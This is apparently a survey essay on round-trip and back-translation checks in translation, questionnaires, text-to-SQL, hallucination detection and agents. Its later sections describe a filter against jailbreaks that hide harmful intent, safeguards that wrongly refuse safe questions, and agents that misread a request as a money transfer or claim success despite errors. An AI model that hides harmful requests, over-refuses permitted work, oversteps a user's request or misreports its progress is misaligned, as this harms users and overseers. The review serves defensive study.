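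Stakes and expertise probably matter as well. A physician knows what an antibiotic instruction should contain and what a wrong dose can do, while a person helping a neighbour may not know which details are important. At the end of the experiment, the physicians who saw back-translations rated their confidence in using the system at work at only 1.6 out of 5, compared with 2.6 for the group that saw quality labels. By contrast, Zouhar and colleagues' participants, who were filling in web forms, became more confident. No experiment has varied the stakes while keeping everything else the same, so their effect is still a guess.

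Zouhar and colleagues back-translated with research systems, and the other two teams used Google Translate. Oksanen points out that none of these studies tested a back-translator trained on the kind of document it checks, and that such a back-translator hid many more errors in the machinery manuals.

Oksanen cites a pilot study in which users trusted fluent but wrong translations more than clumsy ones. A clumsy back-translation prompts readers to check more carefully, even when the problem arose only in the reverse step. A better translation system produces fewer of these false alarms, but it also removes a cue that might have led readers to a real error. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025) adds that people's trust depends on the types of errors they have seen before, so someone who has seen only harmless oddities may learn to ignore them.

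*Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a more recent experiment that offers a way to measure reliance when users have money at stake. For each sentence, users either accept a machine translation or pay for a professional one out of their reward. A fixed question-answering system then works from the text they chose, so they can't make up for a bad translation with their own knowledge. Showing some users a back-translation would test whether it helps them pay for professional translations of the sentences that need them, which none of the three earlier experiments measured.

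### Professionals who compare questionnaires

Trained readers might do better than the public. Survey researchers have compared questionnaires with their back-translations since Brislin's time, usually with a human translator and plenty of time.

Using the 2012 European Quality of Life Survey, Behr found that the flaws reported depend partly on who compares the English original with its back-translation. She considers the problems that back-translation missed in that survey more serious than its false alarms.

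Eurofound, the EU agency that runs the survey, requires a translated question to match the original in meaning, provoke the same reaction and keep the same range of answers. An English reader can hardly judge from a back-translation how someone in Finland or Greece will react to the question.

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment with patients. In *Cross-cultural adaption of the Health Education Impact Questionnaire*, Epstein, Osborne and colleagues (2015) produced four French versions of an English questionnaire, using back-translation, expert committee review, both or neither. They randomly assigned the versions to 4,074 people with rheumatoid arthritis, chronic kidney failure or diabetes. Fifteen bilingual people also compared the versions with the English original.

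The bilingual judges preferred the versions that a committee had reviewed (*p* = 0.0026). Epstein and colleagues conclude that the committee helped ensure accurate content, while back-translation had only a "moderate impact". However, the patients' answers had similar statistical properties whichever version they received. Either the remaining flaws were too small to affect the answers, or the statistical tests could not detect their effect.

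Similarly, *Cultural adaptation and validation of the Attribution Questionnaire* reports that when researchers adapted a questionnaire about stigma for use in Sweden, the expert committee, not the back-translation, identified the problems of meaning. This observation comes from one project without a comparison group.

In 2019, Behr and Hanke planned a direct comparison between back-translation and review by a team that works on the translated text itself. They expected the two methods to perform equally well on simple questions with experienced translators, and the team to do better where exact wording matters. In the finished experiment, both methods started from the same German translations, which contained 29 problems. Back-translation left 22 of them uncorrected, while the team corrected them all. The researchers then tested 15 questions in a web survey. Five drew significantly different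 answers in the two versions, but the researchers could clearly trace only one of these differences to a remaining error.

These results favour people who can read the translation, but such people are often unavailable, and researchers then still use back-translation. *Lost in Translation* (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to translate a set of test questions for AI models into 24 languages. The researchers couldn't find qualified readers for all of the languages, so they translated everything back and had one English expert rate about 200 examples. The expert rated 55.7% perfect, 43.8% good and 0.5% bad, which the researchers took as proof of high quality.

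The sample contains only about eight examples per language, and the expert could object only to errors that were still visible in English. To support the English ratings, the researchers also had native speakers evaluate 300 Bengali examples. This check was sensible but covered only one of the 24 languages, and a back-translator that works well for Bengali may still obscure errors in languages with less training data.

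## Semantic parsing: queries and formulas restated for the user

Someone who asks a database a question in English usually can't read the query that fetches the answer. In 1974 Edgar Codd, who had devised the relational model behind most modern databases, proposed Rendezvous, a system to deal with this. It would discuss the question with the user, restate it in English, and send the query to the database only when the user was satisfied with the restatement.

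Codd was thinking of people who query a database only occasionally. He wrote that a system should not "assume that [the user] remembers anything" from earlier sessions (quoted by jpmonteiro in *Codd's Dream*). He later advised that such a system must "talk back" in the user's own language, but more precisely than the average user would (quoted by Hainline, 1986, in *Validation of Queries to a Relational Data Base*).

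*Paraphrasing Questions Using Given and New Information* (McKeown, 1983) gives an example from Rendezvous. The user asks for certain projects and adds that pipes were sent to them in February 1975. Rendezvous replies that it will print the name of every project that received "a shipment of a part named pipe" that month. If the database lists copper pipe as a separate part, a user who wanted all kinds of pipe can see that the query will miss some.

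### One question, two queries

Rendezvous built its restatements from ready-made phrases with slots to fill, which someone had to write by hand for each database. McKeown replaced these with a grammar in her paraphraser for CO-OP, a question-answering system from 1979. One of her examples is the question "Which students read books on computers dating from the '60s?" Either the books or the computers could date from the 1960s. In a modern query language, the two readings might differ in a single condition:

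| Reading | Condition in the query | Wording that exposes the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Old computers | `computers.year BETWEEN 1960 AND 1969` | "those computers date from the '60s" |
| Old books | `books.year BETWEEN 1960 AND 1969` | "those books date from the '60s" |

A student who read a 1985 history of 1960s computers belongs on the first list but not the second. If the system restated either query as "students who read books on computers from the 1960s", the user would approve it whichever list they wanted. McKeown's wording avoids this by pulling the clause out of the sentence and repeating the noun it belongs to. (She wrote these two restatements as an illustration and did not run them on the system.)

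The paraphraser splits a question into what the user takes for granted, what they want to know, and any description of the thing they are looking for. It rewords "Which division of the computing facility works on projects using oceanography research?" to begin with "Assuming that there are projects using oceanography research" and end with an instruction to look for a division of the computing facility. The opening shows the user an assumption that may be false. If there are no such projects, the user learns nothing about the divisions from the answer "none".

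This method can miss misunderstandings, though. A question with no clauses or prepositional phrases can come back unchanged, which gives the user nothing to check. The paraphraser also doesn't substitute synonyms. If the system takes "users" to mean everyone with an account, and the person asking means everyone who logged in this month, the word "users" appears in both versions and the person can't see the difference. CO-OP also restated the parser's output, not the final database query, so the paraphrase would not reveal a mistake made between those two stages.

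McKeown found the restatements useful for spotting wrong parses while she developed the system. She left tests with many real users for later.

Thompson, Ross and colleagues, in *Building Usable Menu-Based Natural Language Interfaces To Databases* (1983), doubted that users would cope. They write that people have some trouble comparing a restatement with their own wording, and often have trouble choosing between several paraphrases. They give no figures for either claim, and they were developing a competing product at Texas Instruments, in which users built questions from menus. But they also offered a simple alternative to paraphrasing. When a question had two readings, their system kept the words and changed the layout, roughly like this:

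```
Find courses that are prerequisites of courses
    (1) in the Computer Science department
    and (2) worth 3 credits

Find courses
    (1) that are prerequisites of courses
        in the Computer Science department
    and (2) worth 3 credits
```

A four-credit mathematics course that students need for a three-credit computing course fits the first reading but not the second. The layout shows which course "worth 3 credits" describes, and the user doesn't have to check whether a new wording means the same as the old one.

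### A clear question and a wrong query

A query can be wrong even when the question has only one sensible reading. Hainline, who studied people who write their own queries, cites a 1977 experiment by Phyllis Reisner in which about one query in ten ran normally but answered the wrong question. The rate was nearly the same for programmers and non-programmers, between 10.2% and 11.5% in all four groups. Reisner considered these errors less serious than queries that would not run. Hainline disagrees, because users can at least tell that something is wrong when a query won't run.

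His thesis describes a program that turns such queries back into stilted English by fixed rules. One of the mistakes it addresses is easy to make with a table like this, which has a row for each language a person speaks:

| Person | Languages |
|---|---|
| Adam | English, French |
| Gunther | German |
| Jean | French |
| Uli | English, French, German |
| Zahid | English |

Suppose someone wants to list the people who don't speak French. A natural query keeps every row where the language is not French and lists the names. It returns Adam, Gunther, Uli and Zahid, but Adam and Uli speak French as well as another language. The correct query starts with everyone and removes the French speakers, leaving Gunther and Zahid.

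"People who speak a language other than French" describes the faulty query accurately, and a careful reader can see that it isn't what they asked for. A language model asked for a short, natural summary could easily hide the mistake by writing "People whose language is not French" instead, because that sounds like something a person would want to know.

Another pair of queries in the thesis differs only in the order of two operations. One query finds people who speak a language but read none, and the other finds people who speak some language that they don't read. Only the second query returns someone who speaks English and French but reads only English. The formal queries look almost identical, so their English restatements are easier to check.

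### Choosing a query by how well it regenerates the question

A reverse step can also work without a reader. Yin and Neubig (2019), in *Reranking for Neural Semantic Parsing*, had a parser propose several queries or programs for each request, then used a second model to help choose among them. For a request *x* and a candidate *y*, the score has the form

score(*y*) = *w*₁ log *p*(*y* | *x*) + *w*₂ log *p*(*x* | *y*) + other terms

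The first term is the parser's confidence in the candidate, and the second is the probability that the reverse model would produce the original request from it. The other terms include a direct check, from a model that scores the request and candidate together. The weights come from training.

If a user asks for flights from Boston to Denver on Monday, the parser might give a probability of 0.5 to a query that leaves out the day and 0.3 to one that includes it. The reverse model might give the user's request a probability of 0.001 given the shorter query and 0.02 given the longer one, because nothing in the shorter query would lead it to write "on Monday". If the system weights the two models equally and uses no other terms, the shorter query scores 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0005 and the longer one scores 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006, so the system picks the longer one.

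The reverse model helps only because it and the parser make different mistakes. If the parser's probabilities were exactly right, its top-ranked candidate would already be the best choice. The method always selects a candidate, even when every candidate is wrong, and it never writes out a reconstruction that the user could read.

All the terms together raised accuracy by up to 2.9 percentage points on one collection of Python code and BLEU by up to 5.7 points on another. The parsers were small and trained separately for each collection, so these gains are now mainly of historical interest.

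*Grounded Adaptation for Zero-shot Executable Semantic Parsing* (Zhong et al., 2020) used a round trip to make training data for databases the parser had never seen. The system generates a query for the new database and writes a question for it, and the parser then translates the question back into a query. The system keeps the pair only if the two queries agree. Training on these pairs improved the parser on three benchmarks, and the filter was central to the gain.

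The filter tends to keep questions the parser can already handle and discards correct pairs that the parser gets wrong, which might have been the most useful for training it. Like the round trips for existing code, it starts from an artifact rather than a user's request.

Some more recent data pipelines compare the question with the query directly instead of reconstructing the query from the question. In *Skeletons Matter* (2025), a model writes a question for an SQL query, and the next prompt gives a model both and asks it to correct the query if they don't match. *SemanticAgent* (2026) gives a model the database's structure, the question and the query, and asks it to judge the match with a 1 or a 0.

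### Back-translation in recent text-to-SQL systems

*Text-to-SQL* systems translate ordinary questions into SQL, the standard query language for relational databases. *GBV-SQL* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds a round trip into such a system. The paper opens with an error that the check is meant to catch. A user asks for the charter number of the school whose average writing score is 499. The database already stores each school's average, so the right query looks for a row with 499 in that column. The model instead groups the schools by charter number and averages the stored averages.

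If two schools shared a charter number and had average writing scores of 489 and 509, the model's query would return that number, although neither school averaged 499. "Charter numbers with an average writing score of 499" describes both the model's query and the intended one. To expose the error, a restatement has to make clear that the query averages several schools' averages.

Chen and colleagues ask for a detailed explanation that covers each part of the query and how the database will execute it. A model compares this explanation with the question and rewrites the query if the two differ. In a further call, the model chooses between the old and new queries, given the results of both.

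To measure this step's contribution, they reran the system without it on BIRD, a benchmark of difficult questions about realistic databases. The counts below follow from their percentages.

| BIRD questions | Total | Right with back-translation | Right without | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 925 | 643 | 634 | 9 |
| Moderate | 465 | 254 | 245 | 9 |
| Challenging | 144 | 73 | 69 | 4 |
| All | 1,534 | 970 (63.2%) | 948 (61.8%) | 22 |

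The gain is small, and it may not come from the back-translation. Removing that step also removes a second look at the query and a chance to rewrite it. The experiment doesn't test a direct check followed by a rewrite, which would provide both without back-translation. The totals show only the net effect, not how many correct queries the step made incorrect.

The benchmark's answers are also unreliable. Chen and colleagues checked a tenth of these BIRD questions and found a flaw in the question, the reference query or the database in over 30% of cases. If that share holds throughout, more than 460 of the 1,534 questions have such a flaw, which makes a difference of 22 questions hard to interpret.

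*Confidence Scoring for LLM-Generated SQL in Supply Chain Data Extraction* (2025) describes a variant called CycleSQL, which runs the query and then explains the result in English. This could expose errors that a user would miss in a description of the query. In the French example, a user who reads that Adam is on the list because he speaks English would see what had gone wrong.

There is better evidence for other ways of spotting wrong SQL. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) cites Richardson's comparison of how well different methods rank correct queries above wrong ones, where a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Methods that use only the model's outputs, such as checking whether several sampled queries return the same result, scored about 0.61 to 0.68. A language model acting as judge scored 0.72 to 0.78, and a group of such judges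 from two companies scored about 0.82.

So asking a judge worked better than counting votes, which fits the earlier point that a majority can share a misreading. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) nevertheless recommends comparing the results of several queries when users need high assurance and have the resources to run them. It groups methods for estimating confidence into agreement between samples, the model's internal probabilities, and signals from running the query, and doesn't include back-translation as a category.

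*NL2SQL-BUGs* (2025) provides a fairer way to test the round trip. It pairs each of 2,018 questions with a query that experts checked, marking any errors. Running both a blind round trip and a direct check on these pairs, as claimcheck did for specifications, would give each method's detection and false alarm rates, which the gain on BIRD does not show.

### A spreadsheet tool that restates its code

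Users can also learn from a restatement how to word their questions. *Natural Language Interfaces to Databases* (Androutsopoulos, Ritchie and Thanisch, 1995) describes an older system that could find the capitals of countries "bordering the Baltic and bordering Sweden" but not of countries "bordering the Baltic and Sweden". Its users could not tell which wording would work, or whether a query failed because the system lacked the grammar or the data.

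Language models accept almost any wording, but users still have to guess which wording will produce the right program. *What It Wants Me To Say* (Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) describes an Excel tool built to help with this. The user types a request, OpenAI's Codex model turns it into Python, and the tool runs the program and shows the result. Fixed rules also translate the code, which the user never sees, into a list of English steps that the user can edit and submit as a new request.

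In their example, a journalist has a table listing each astronaut's total hours in space and missions, separated by commas. She asks the tool to "calculate average mission length". The program divides the hours by the number of times "STS" appears in the list, because shuttle missions have names like STS-119. That fails for missions on other spacecraft, and some cells come out empty. She sees from the second step on the screen that the tool is counting "STS", so she changes that step to count the commas and add one.

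The empty cells gave her a reason to look, but other wrong rows looked normal. Joseph Acaba spent 3,307 hours in space on two missions, one on the shuttle and one on a Soyuz. The faulty program finds only one "STS", so it reports an average of 3,307 hours per mission instead of 1,653.5. Someone who looked only at his row would have to read the steps to notice the error.

The steps have to instruct the model and explain the code to the user, and these aims sometimes conflict. "String" guides the model well but means nothing to most spreadsheet users, so Liu and colleagues used "text" after checking that the model interpreted it correctly. Python counts positions from zero, so a person's item 1 is item 0 in the code. The tool adds one to positions before showing them to the user and subtracts one before sending them to the model.

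Liu and colleagues tested whether the steps lead back to the same program. They generated a program from a request, restated that program, and had Codex write a second program from the restatement. The two programs gave the same output about 85% of the time, both for 126 requests based on questions from an online programming forum and for 191 requests that people typed during the user study. The count of 191 leaves out requests whose programs the fixed rules could not restate.

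In about 15% of cases, sending the steps back unchanged would alter the output, so a user who edited one step might see a difference that the edit didn't cause. As with the statutes, a wrong program can also pass the test. For example, "count 'STS'" would probably lead back to code that counts "STS".

### The study of the spreadsheet tool

Liu and colleagues asked 24 people to solve three spreadsheet problems while thinking aloud. Half used the tool with restated steps. The other half used a version that gave general advice on writing requests: describing the task in steps, specifying the expected kind of result, and avoiding terms that need background knowledge. This was a stronger comparison than a version with no help.

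The people who saw restated steps recovered better when the system misunderstood them. They also better understood what it could do and how to phrase requests, and felt more confident and in control.

Greater confidence is useful only if the results are right, as the web-form study of back-translation showed. This experiment was not designed to measure how often people accept a wrong program, and participants decided for themselves when a task was finished. The tool's intended users have little or no training in programming, but 14 of the 24 participants had moderate or high programming experience and only three had little or none. A phrase like "count 'STS' from column Missions" may be much clearer to someone who has written code.

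### Choosing and correcting queries

In *Explaining Queries over Web Tables to Non-Experts* (2019), Berant and colleagues asked users to pick from several candidate queries for a question about a table, instead of approving a single one. Each query was explained in English and by highlighting the cells it used. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and found that the explanations made the system's answers more accurate.

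Users can spot a mistake more easily when they choose between candidates. A person who sees only "people who speak a language other than French" may not notice the problem, but the difference is hard to miss when "people who don't speak French" appears next to it. If none of the candidates is correct, for example because the parser made the same mistake in all of them, the user can only reject the whole list.

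*Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (Tian et al., 2023) describes a tool that explains a query one step at a time and lets the user correct the query by rewriting a faulty step in English. In tests that included a study with 24 participants, the tool worked better than several existing methods. But the user has to find the faulty step first, and will leave it unedited if it sounds right.

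These studies suggest that people can use restated queries when the task is small and they have a table of data in front of them. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found much worse results with more abstract material. They gave 62 people, some with experience in formal methods and some with none, sets of rules for an agent playing capture the flag on a grid. The rules were in signal temporal logic, which describes how quantities may change over time. Participants were asked whether the rules would keep the agent safe and let it complete its task.

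Participants answered correctly only 45% of the time on average, and putting the formulas into English did not solve the problem. They tended to accept the rules, which made them more accurate when the rules were valid and less accurate when they were not. They were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, and people familiar with formal methods were especially likely to be overconfident.

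Participants had to imagine every route the rules would allow, which is harder than comparing a request with its restatement. So 45% is not an estimate of how often people would miss a mismatch between two sentences. But users who approve a specification often rely on the same kind of judgment about what it allows. They may agree that a restated rule matches what they typed without noticing that it permits something dangerous.

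### Showing parts of a formula

*nl2spec* (2023) presents a tool that lets the user check a translation phrase by phrase. A language model turns an English requirement into temporal logic and lists which phrase became which part of the formula. The user can correct an entry in the list, and the model translates the sentence again using the correction. The list shows the user where a misreading occurred, which a restatement of the whole formula may not.

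A list of parts can be right even when the formula is wrong, because it may not show how the parts fit together. Take the requirement "Every request is eventually followed by a reply". In temporal logic, G means "at every moment" and F means "at some moment from now on", so the correct formula is

G(request → F reply)

If the brackets move, it becomes

(G request) → F reply

The faulty formula requires a reply only if a request is present at every moment. Both formulas turn "every" into G and "eventually" into F, so a list of those two translations would look the same for each. But only the faulty formula allows a single request to arrive and never be answered. Asking the user whether that should be allowed would expose the error without making them read any logic.

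### Showing an example that separates two readings

The same approach works when the English itself is ambiguous. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) uses the instruction "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A." It accepts two formulas as correct translations:

- F₍₀,₁₀₎ B ∨ (G₍₀,₁₀₎ ¬A ∧ F₍₀,₁₀₎ C)
- G₍₀,₁₀₎ ¬A ∧ F₍₀,₁₀₎ (B ∨ C)

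Here the numbers give the time window in seconds. The first formula requires a robot to avoid A only if it chooses to go to C, while the second requires it to avoid A either way.

A back-translation of either formula could easily repeat the original sentence, and the user would approve it without learning that there was a choice between two formulas. An example route shows the difference. If the robot passes through A after three seconds and reaches B after eight, its route satisfies the first formula but violates the second. The user only has to decide whether that route is acceptable.

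Database questions allow the same kind of test. A system could run both French queries and find a person who is on only one list, such as Adam, who speaks English and French. It could then ask the user whether Adam should be included, instead of asking them to compare two descriptions. The answer "no" rules out the faulty query. For the question about old computers, the system could ask about the student who read the 1985 history.

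To find a useful example, the system needs at least two candidate queries that behave differently. If it has only the faulty French query, or several versions that all return Adam, it has no difference to ask about. It could still show a few rows of the result, but the user would have to notice unprompted that Adam shouldn't be there. The example also has to appear in the data, or the system has to invent one. In a table where everyone speaks only one language, both French queries return the same people, and the mistake stays hidden until someone bilingual is added.

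## Recovering the request from a free-form answer

A database query has to contain every condition the computer will apply, but a free-form answer can leave out the conditions in the question. Suppose a shopper asks a chatbot how long she has to return a coat she bought in the sale, and it replies "14 days". The same reply would fit a question about a holiday or a free trial, so a reverse step that sees only the reply could not recover her question, even if the answer is right.

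Longer answers often repeat the question, which causes the opposite problem. Suppose the shop accepts returns of full-price goods for 30 days but of sale goods for only 14. The chatbot looks up the general rule and replies, "You can return a coat you bought in the sale within 30 days." That is the rule for full-price coats, but because the reply mentions the sale, the question reconstructed from it still matches the shopper's. The check therefore passes, even though a shopper who relies on the answer could miss the 14-day deadline.

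### Invented facts

Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues (2024), in *InterrogateLLM*, used reconstruction to detect invented facts. They reasoned that if a model makes up the cast of a film, reconstruction is unlikely to identify the film from those names.

One method gives a model a few example questions with answers, then a new question to answer. To reverse the process, it puts each example answer before its question, adds the new answer at the end, and has a model write the question that belongs to it. It repeats this reverse step five times, turns the questions into vectors, and averages the similarity of the reconstructed questions to the original. If the average is below 0.91, the method treats the answer as invented.

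Yehuda and colleagues asked for the casts of 3,000 films, the authors and publication years of 3,000 books, and the capitals of 181 countries. Such questions suit the method because few films share a cast, and a list of actors doesn't repeat the film's title. They acknowledge that the method has trouble when many questions have the same answer.

The models were old and often made things up. The smaller of two Llama-2 models got the cast wrong for 87% of the films. The table shows how well each method separated right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

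| Model and topic | Round trip | Repeated answers | Similarity of question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, films | 0.818 | 0.782 | 0.709 |
| GPT-3, books | 0.710 | 0.685 | 0.530 |
| Llama-2 7B, films | 0.874 | 0.820 | 0.770 |
| Llama-2 7B, books | 0.822 | 0.784 | 0.641 |
| Llama-2 13B, films | 0.842 | 0.794 | 0.728 |
| Llama-2 13B, books | 0.807 | 0.751 | 0.600 |

The middle column is for SelfCheckGPT, which samples more answers to the same question and has a model check whether they support the first answer. The new answers often contained the same mistake as the first, which is also a problem for majority voting.

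The round-trip figures come from three models, each of which reconstructed the question five times. When only the answering model reconstructed the question, the round trip beat SelfCheckGPT by at most 0.035, and it did worse for Llama-2 7B on books. Some models invented an answer and then recovered the right question from it, though using several models made this less common. A model could also recover the right film from a cast list with one invented actor.

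None of these methods is a proper direct check. The last column only measures how similar the question and answer vectors are, and a wrong cast list may be as similar to the question as the right one.

The experiment also didn't distinguish invention from misreading. If a user asks about the 1995 film *Jumanji* and the model lists the cast of the 2017 sequel, the reconstructed question should be about the sequel. But two questions that differ only in a year and a few words might still score above 0.91.

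In *CHORD*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) reran the method on two small Llama 3 models with seven benchmarks, including mathematics, code and tool use. The round trip averaged 0.707 and 0.716 on the two models. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies between repeated answers, averaged 0.697 and 0.706. Asking the models how confident they were averaged only 0.525 on both. So the round trip still works on somewhat newer models, but its lead over comparing repeated answers is about 0.01. The poor result for stated confidence is weak evidence about direct checks by a stronger judge.

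### Rebuilding a maths problem from its solution

A worked solution gives the reverse step more information than a short answer does. *RCoT* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) includes an example in which a mailman delivers four pieces of junk mail to every house in 81 blocks, with 12 houses in each block. The question is how many pieces he should deliver in *each block*, and the correct answer is 48. ChatGPT calculated the total for all the blocks and concluded that he needs to deliver 3,888 pieces "in each block".

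That conclusion repeats the question's words, so the model might have recovered the original question from the conclusion alone. But the reverse step also included the calculation, and the reconstructed question was how many pieces the mailman delivers "in total", so comparing it with the original reveals the mistake.

RCoT then breaks the original problem and the reconstruction into lists of conditions. A model checks whether each condition in one list follows from the other list, and compares the questions the two versions ask. If there are differences, RCoT includes them in a prompt for a new solution from the model that solved the problem.

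Another problem shows why the texts should be compared condition by condition. Rebecca has 99 bananas, 9 eggs and 27 marbles, and wants to split her eggs into groups of three, which makes three groups. The reconstructed question was about grouping all the items, which would make 45. ChatGPT classified the two questions as essentially the same when it compared them as a whole, but comparing their conditions one by one revealed that only the eggs should be grouped.

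On GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, ChatGPT solved 79.0% without the check and 82.0% with it. When it compared whole texts instead of separate conditions, accuracy fell to 74.2%, probably because false alarms led it to change correct solutions. Comparing conditions separately can also cause false alarms. A correct solution to Rebecca's problem doesn't need to mention the bananas or marbles, so the reconstruction may leave them out and the check may report them as overlooked.

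Xue and colleagues also sorted 100 wrong answers by cause and counted how many of the causes RCoT found.

| Cause of the wrong answer | Number | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked a condition | 6 | 5 |
| Invented or changed a condition | 31 | 16 |
| Misread the question | 8 | 5 |
| Calculation, logic or other error | 55 | 0 |

RCoT found 26 of the 45 errors in reading the problem (58%) and no errors of other kinds. This is expected, since a solution with an arithmetic slip still describes the right problem. The sample is small and contains only wrong answers, so it can't be used to estimate a false alarm rate.

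The closest thing to a direct check was a prompt telling ChatGPT to double-check its answer. This raised accuracy on GSM8K only to 79.3%. On AQuA, a harder set of multiple-choice problems, it lowered accuracy from 51.3% to 42.7%, while RCoT raised accuracy from the same baseline to 55.5%. But the prompt didn't specify what to look for, so a fairer test would have compared each condition in the problem directly with the solution, without a reconstruction.

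Majority voting was a stronger baseline. Across seven collections of problems, voting among 30 solutions averaged 83.5% accuracy, while three attempts with RCoT averaged 84.5% and used slightly less text.

*CCQA* (Kim and Yoon, 2025) used reconstruction only when voting was indecisive. Eight small models each wrote five solutions to a problem. If no answer appeared at least three times among a model's five, another small model wrote a question from each solution, and the system chose the solution whose question was most like the original. This beat ordinary voting in 36 of 48 comparisons and lost in five, but the average gain was only 0.9 percentage points. The system also has to choose a solution when all five are wrong.

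### Scoring whether an answer is relevant

Many companies have chatbots that search a set of documents and answer from what they find. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, introduced a set of automatic scores for such systems, one of which uses a round trip. To measure *answer relevance*, a model writes several questions that the answer would fit. The score is their average similarity to the user's question:

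relevance = (1 / *n*) Σᵢ sim(*q*, *qᵢ*)

where *q* is the user's question and *qᵢ* is the *i*th generated question.

The score is designed not to depend on whether the answer is true. The chatbot's false reply about the sale coat would probably score close to 1, while a correct answer of "14 days" could score much lower.

To test the score, Es and colleagues took 50 questions based on Wikipedia pages and had ChatGPT write a normal answer and a deliberately incomplete answer to each. Two people judged which answer was more relevant. The round-trip score agreed with them on 78% of the pairs. ChatGPT agreed with them on 52% when it rated each answer from 0 to 10, and on 40% when it chose between the two answers.

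These direct checks did no better than chance, so beating them proves little. Es and colleagues warn that the order in which a model sees two answers can influence its choice. *ARES* (2023) trained judge models to decide directly whether an answer was relevant, and they were on average 14.4 percentage points more accurate than Ragas. As in the tests on formal specifications, a better judge worked better than reconstruction. The round-trip score is still used, for example in *ragR* (2026), a package for the R programming language.

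### Inferring a harmful request

A safety filter can use a reconstructed request without comparing it with the original. Someone may word a request to hide its harmful purpose, but a response that helps them often reveals that purpose. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, had a model infer the likely request from the response, then gave the inferred request to the chatbot. If the chatbot refused it, the system withheld the original response.

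In tests on three chatbots from 2023, this filter usually blocked more harmful responses than the other safeguards tested. One of those safeguards, which had the chatbot directly rate the harmfulness of its own response, worked reasonably well on only one of the three. The filter depends on the chatbot refusing plainly worded harmful requests.

The filter can refuse harmless requests because one response may fit several purposes. An explanation of how to recognise a forged cheque could help a bank clerk or a forger, and the filter tries to infer the most harmful request that fits. To reduce these refusals, Wang and colleagues ignored an inferred request if the chatbot would have been unlikely to give the original response to it. The average rating of answers to ordinary questions still fell slightly, but less than it did without this step.

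Those ratings don't show how many harmless requests the filter refused, and no later study appears to have counted them. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured wrong refusals for eleven other safeguards. On one model, a strict safeguard refused more than half of a set of safe questions containing sensitive words. More recent classifiers, such as those in *Paved with True Intents* (2026), also state the user's intent before judging it, but they read it from the request itself, so there is no round trip.

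### Inferring a goal from an agent's actions

An AI agent's output is a series of actions, such as clicking buttons, searching and sending messages for its user. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to "request $30", but the agent proposes sending money from the user's account. A reverse step given only this proposal would probably describe it as sending money, and the user could then stop the transfer. The check would have to run before the transfer because the money might not be recoverable afterwards.

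Most goals are harder to infer. In *Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories*, Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues (2024) gave two people records of tasks on websites and Android phones, with screenshots and the action taken at each step, and had them write down what they thought the user had wanted. A description matched the original task only if completing the description would always complete the task, and vice versa.

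| Who inferred the goal | Matches, websites | Matches, Android |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 76% |
| GPT-4 | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58% | 57% |

The researchers assumed that every record showed a successfully completed task, so a check that flagged every mismatch would have raised false alarms on 20% to 24% of the tasks when people did the reverse step and on 41% to 56% when the models did it. Newer models may do better, but the human results suggest that some goals can't be recovered from the actions. If a user asks to turn on the Wi-Fi and it is already on, the record shows only someone opening the settings. A booking at a sushi restaurant could come from a request for that restaurant, for any sushi, or for any restaurant nearby. *Small Models, Big Results* (2025) adds the example of a flight that a user may have chosen for its price or departure time.

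A looser comparison would accept a reconstructed goal that was merely more general or more specific than the original. If people reconstructed the goal, the false alarm rate would fall to 7% for websites and 2% for Android. But the comparison would also accept "purchase a train ticket to Edinburgh" in place of "purchase the earliest train ticket to Edinburgh", so it could miss an agent that had booked a later train.

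An agent's own commentary can make the reconstruction look better than it should. The system in *AgentBrew* (2026) removes the agent's reasoning before inferring what the agent accomplished. The agent wrote that reasoning while it could see the original instruction, and it may say that a step is succeeding when the software has returned an error.

*Cycle-Consistent Search* (An, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) deals with a similar leak in agents that search for information. The method removes the final answer, which often restates the question, and replaces names in the agent's searches with general labels such as "location", but leaves the search results unchanged. Suppose the user wants the population of the city where the Burj Khalifa's architect was born. If the agent looks up the building's structural engineer instead, the question reconstructed from the results will differ from the user's.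 An and colleagues report that agents trained to make their questions recoverable performed about as well as agents trained with correct answers.

Both systems use the inferred goal for training. No published experiment appears to have used an inferred goal to check an agent while it works, or compared such a check with a direct one on the same actions. *When Actions Go Off-Task (2026)* uses a direct check, in which a model is given the user's goal and judges whether each action serves it. For the sushi booking, this model wouldn't have to infer how specific the request was.
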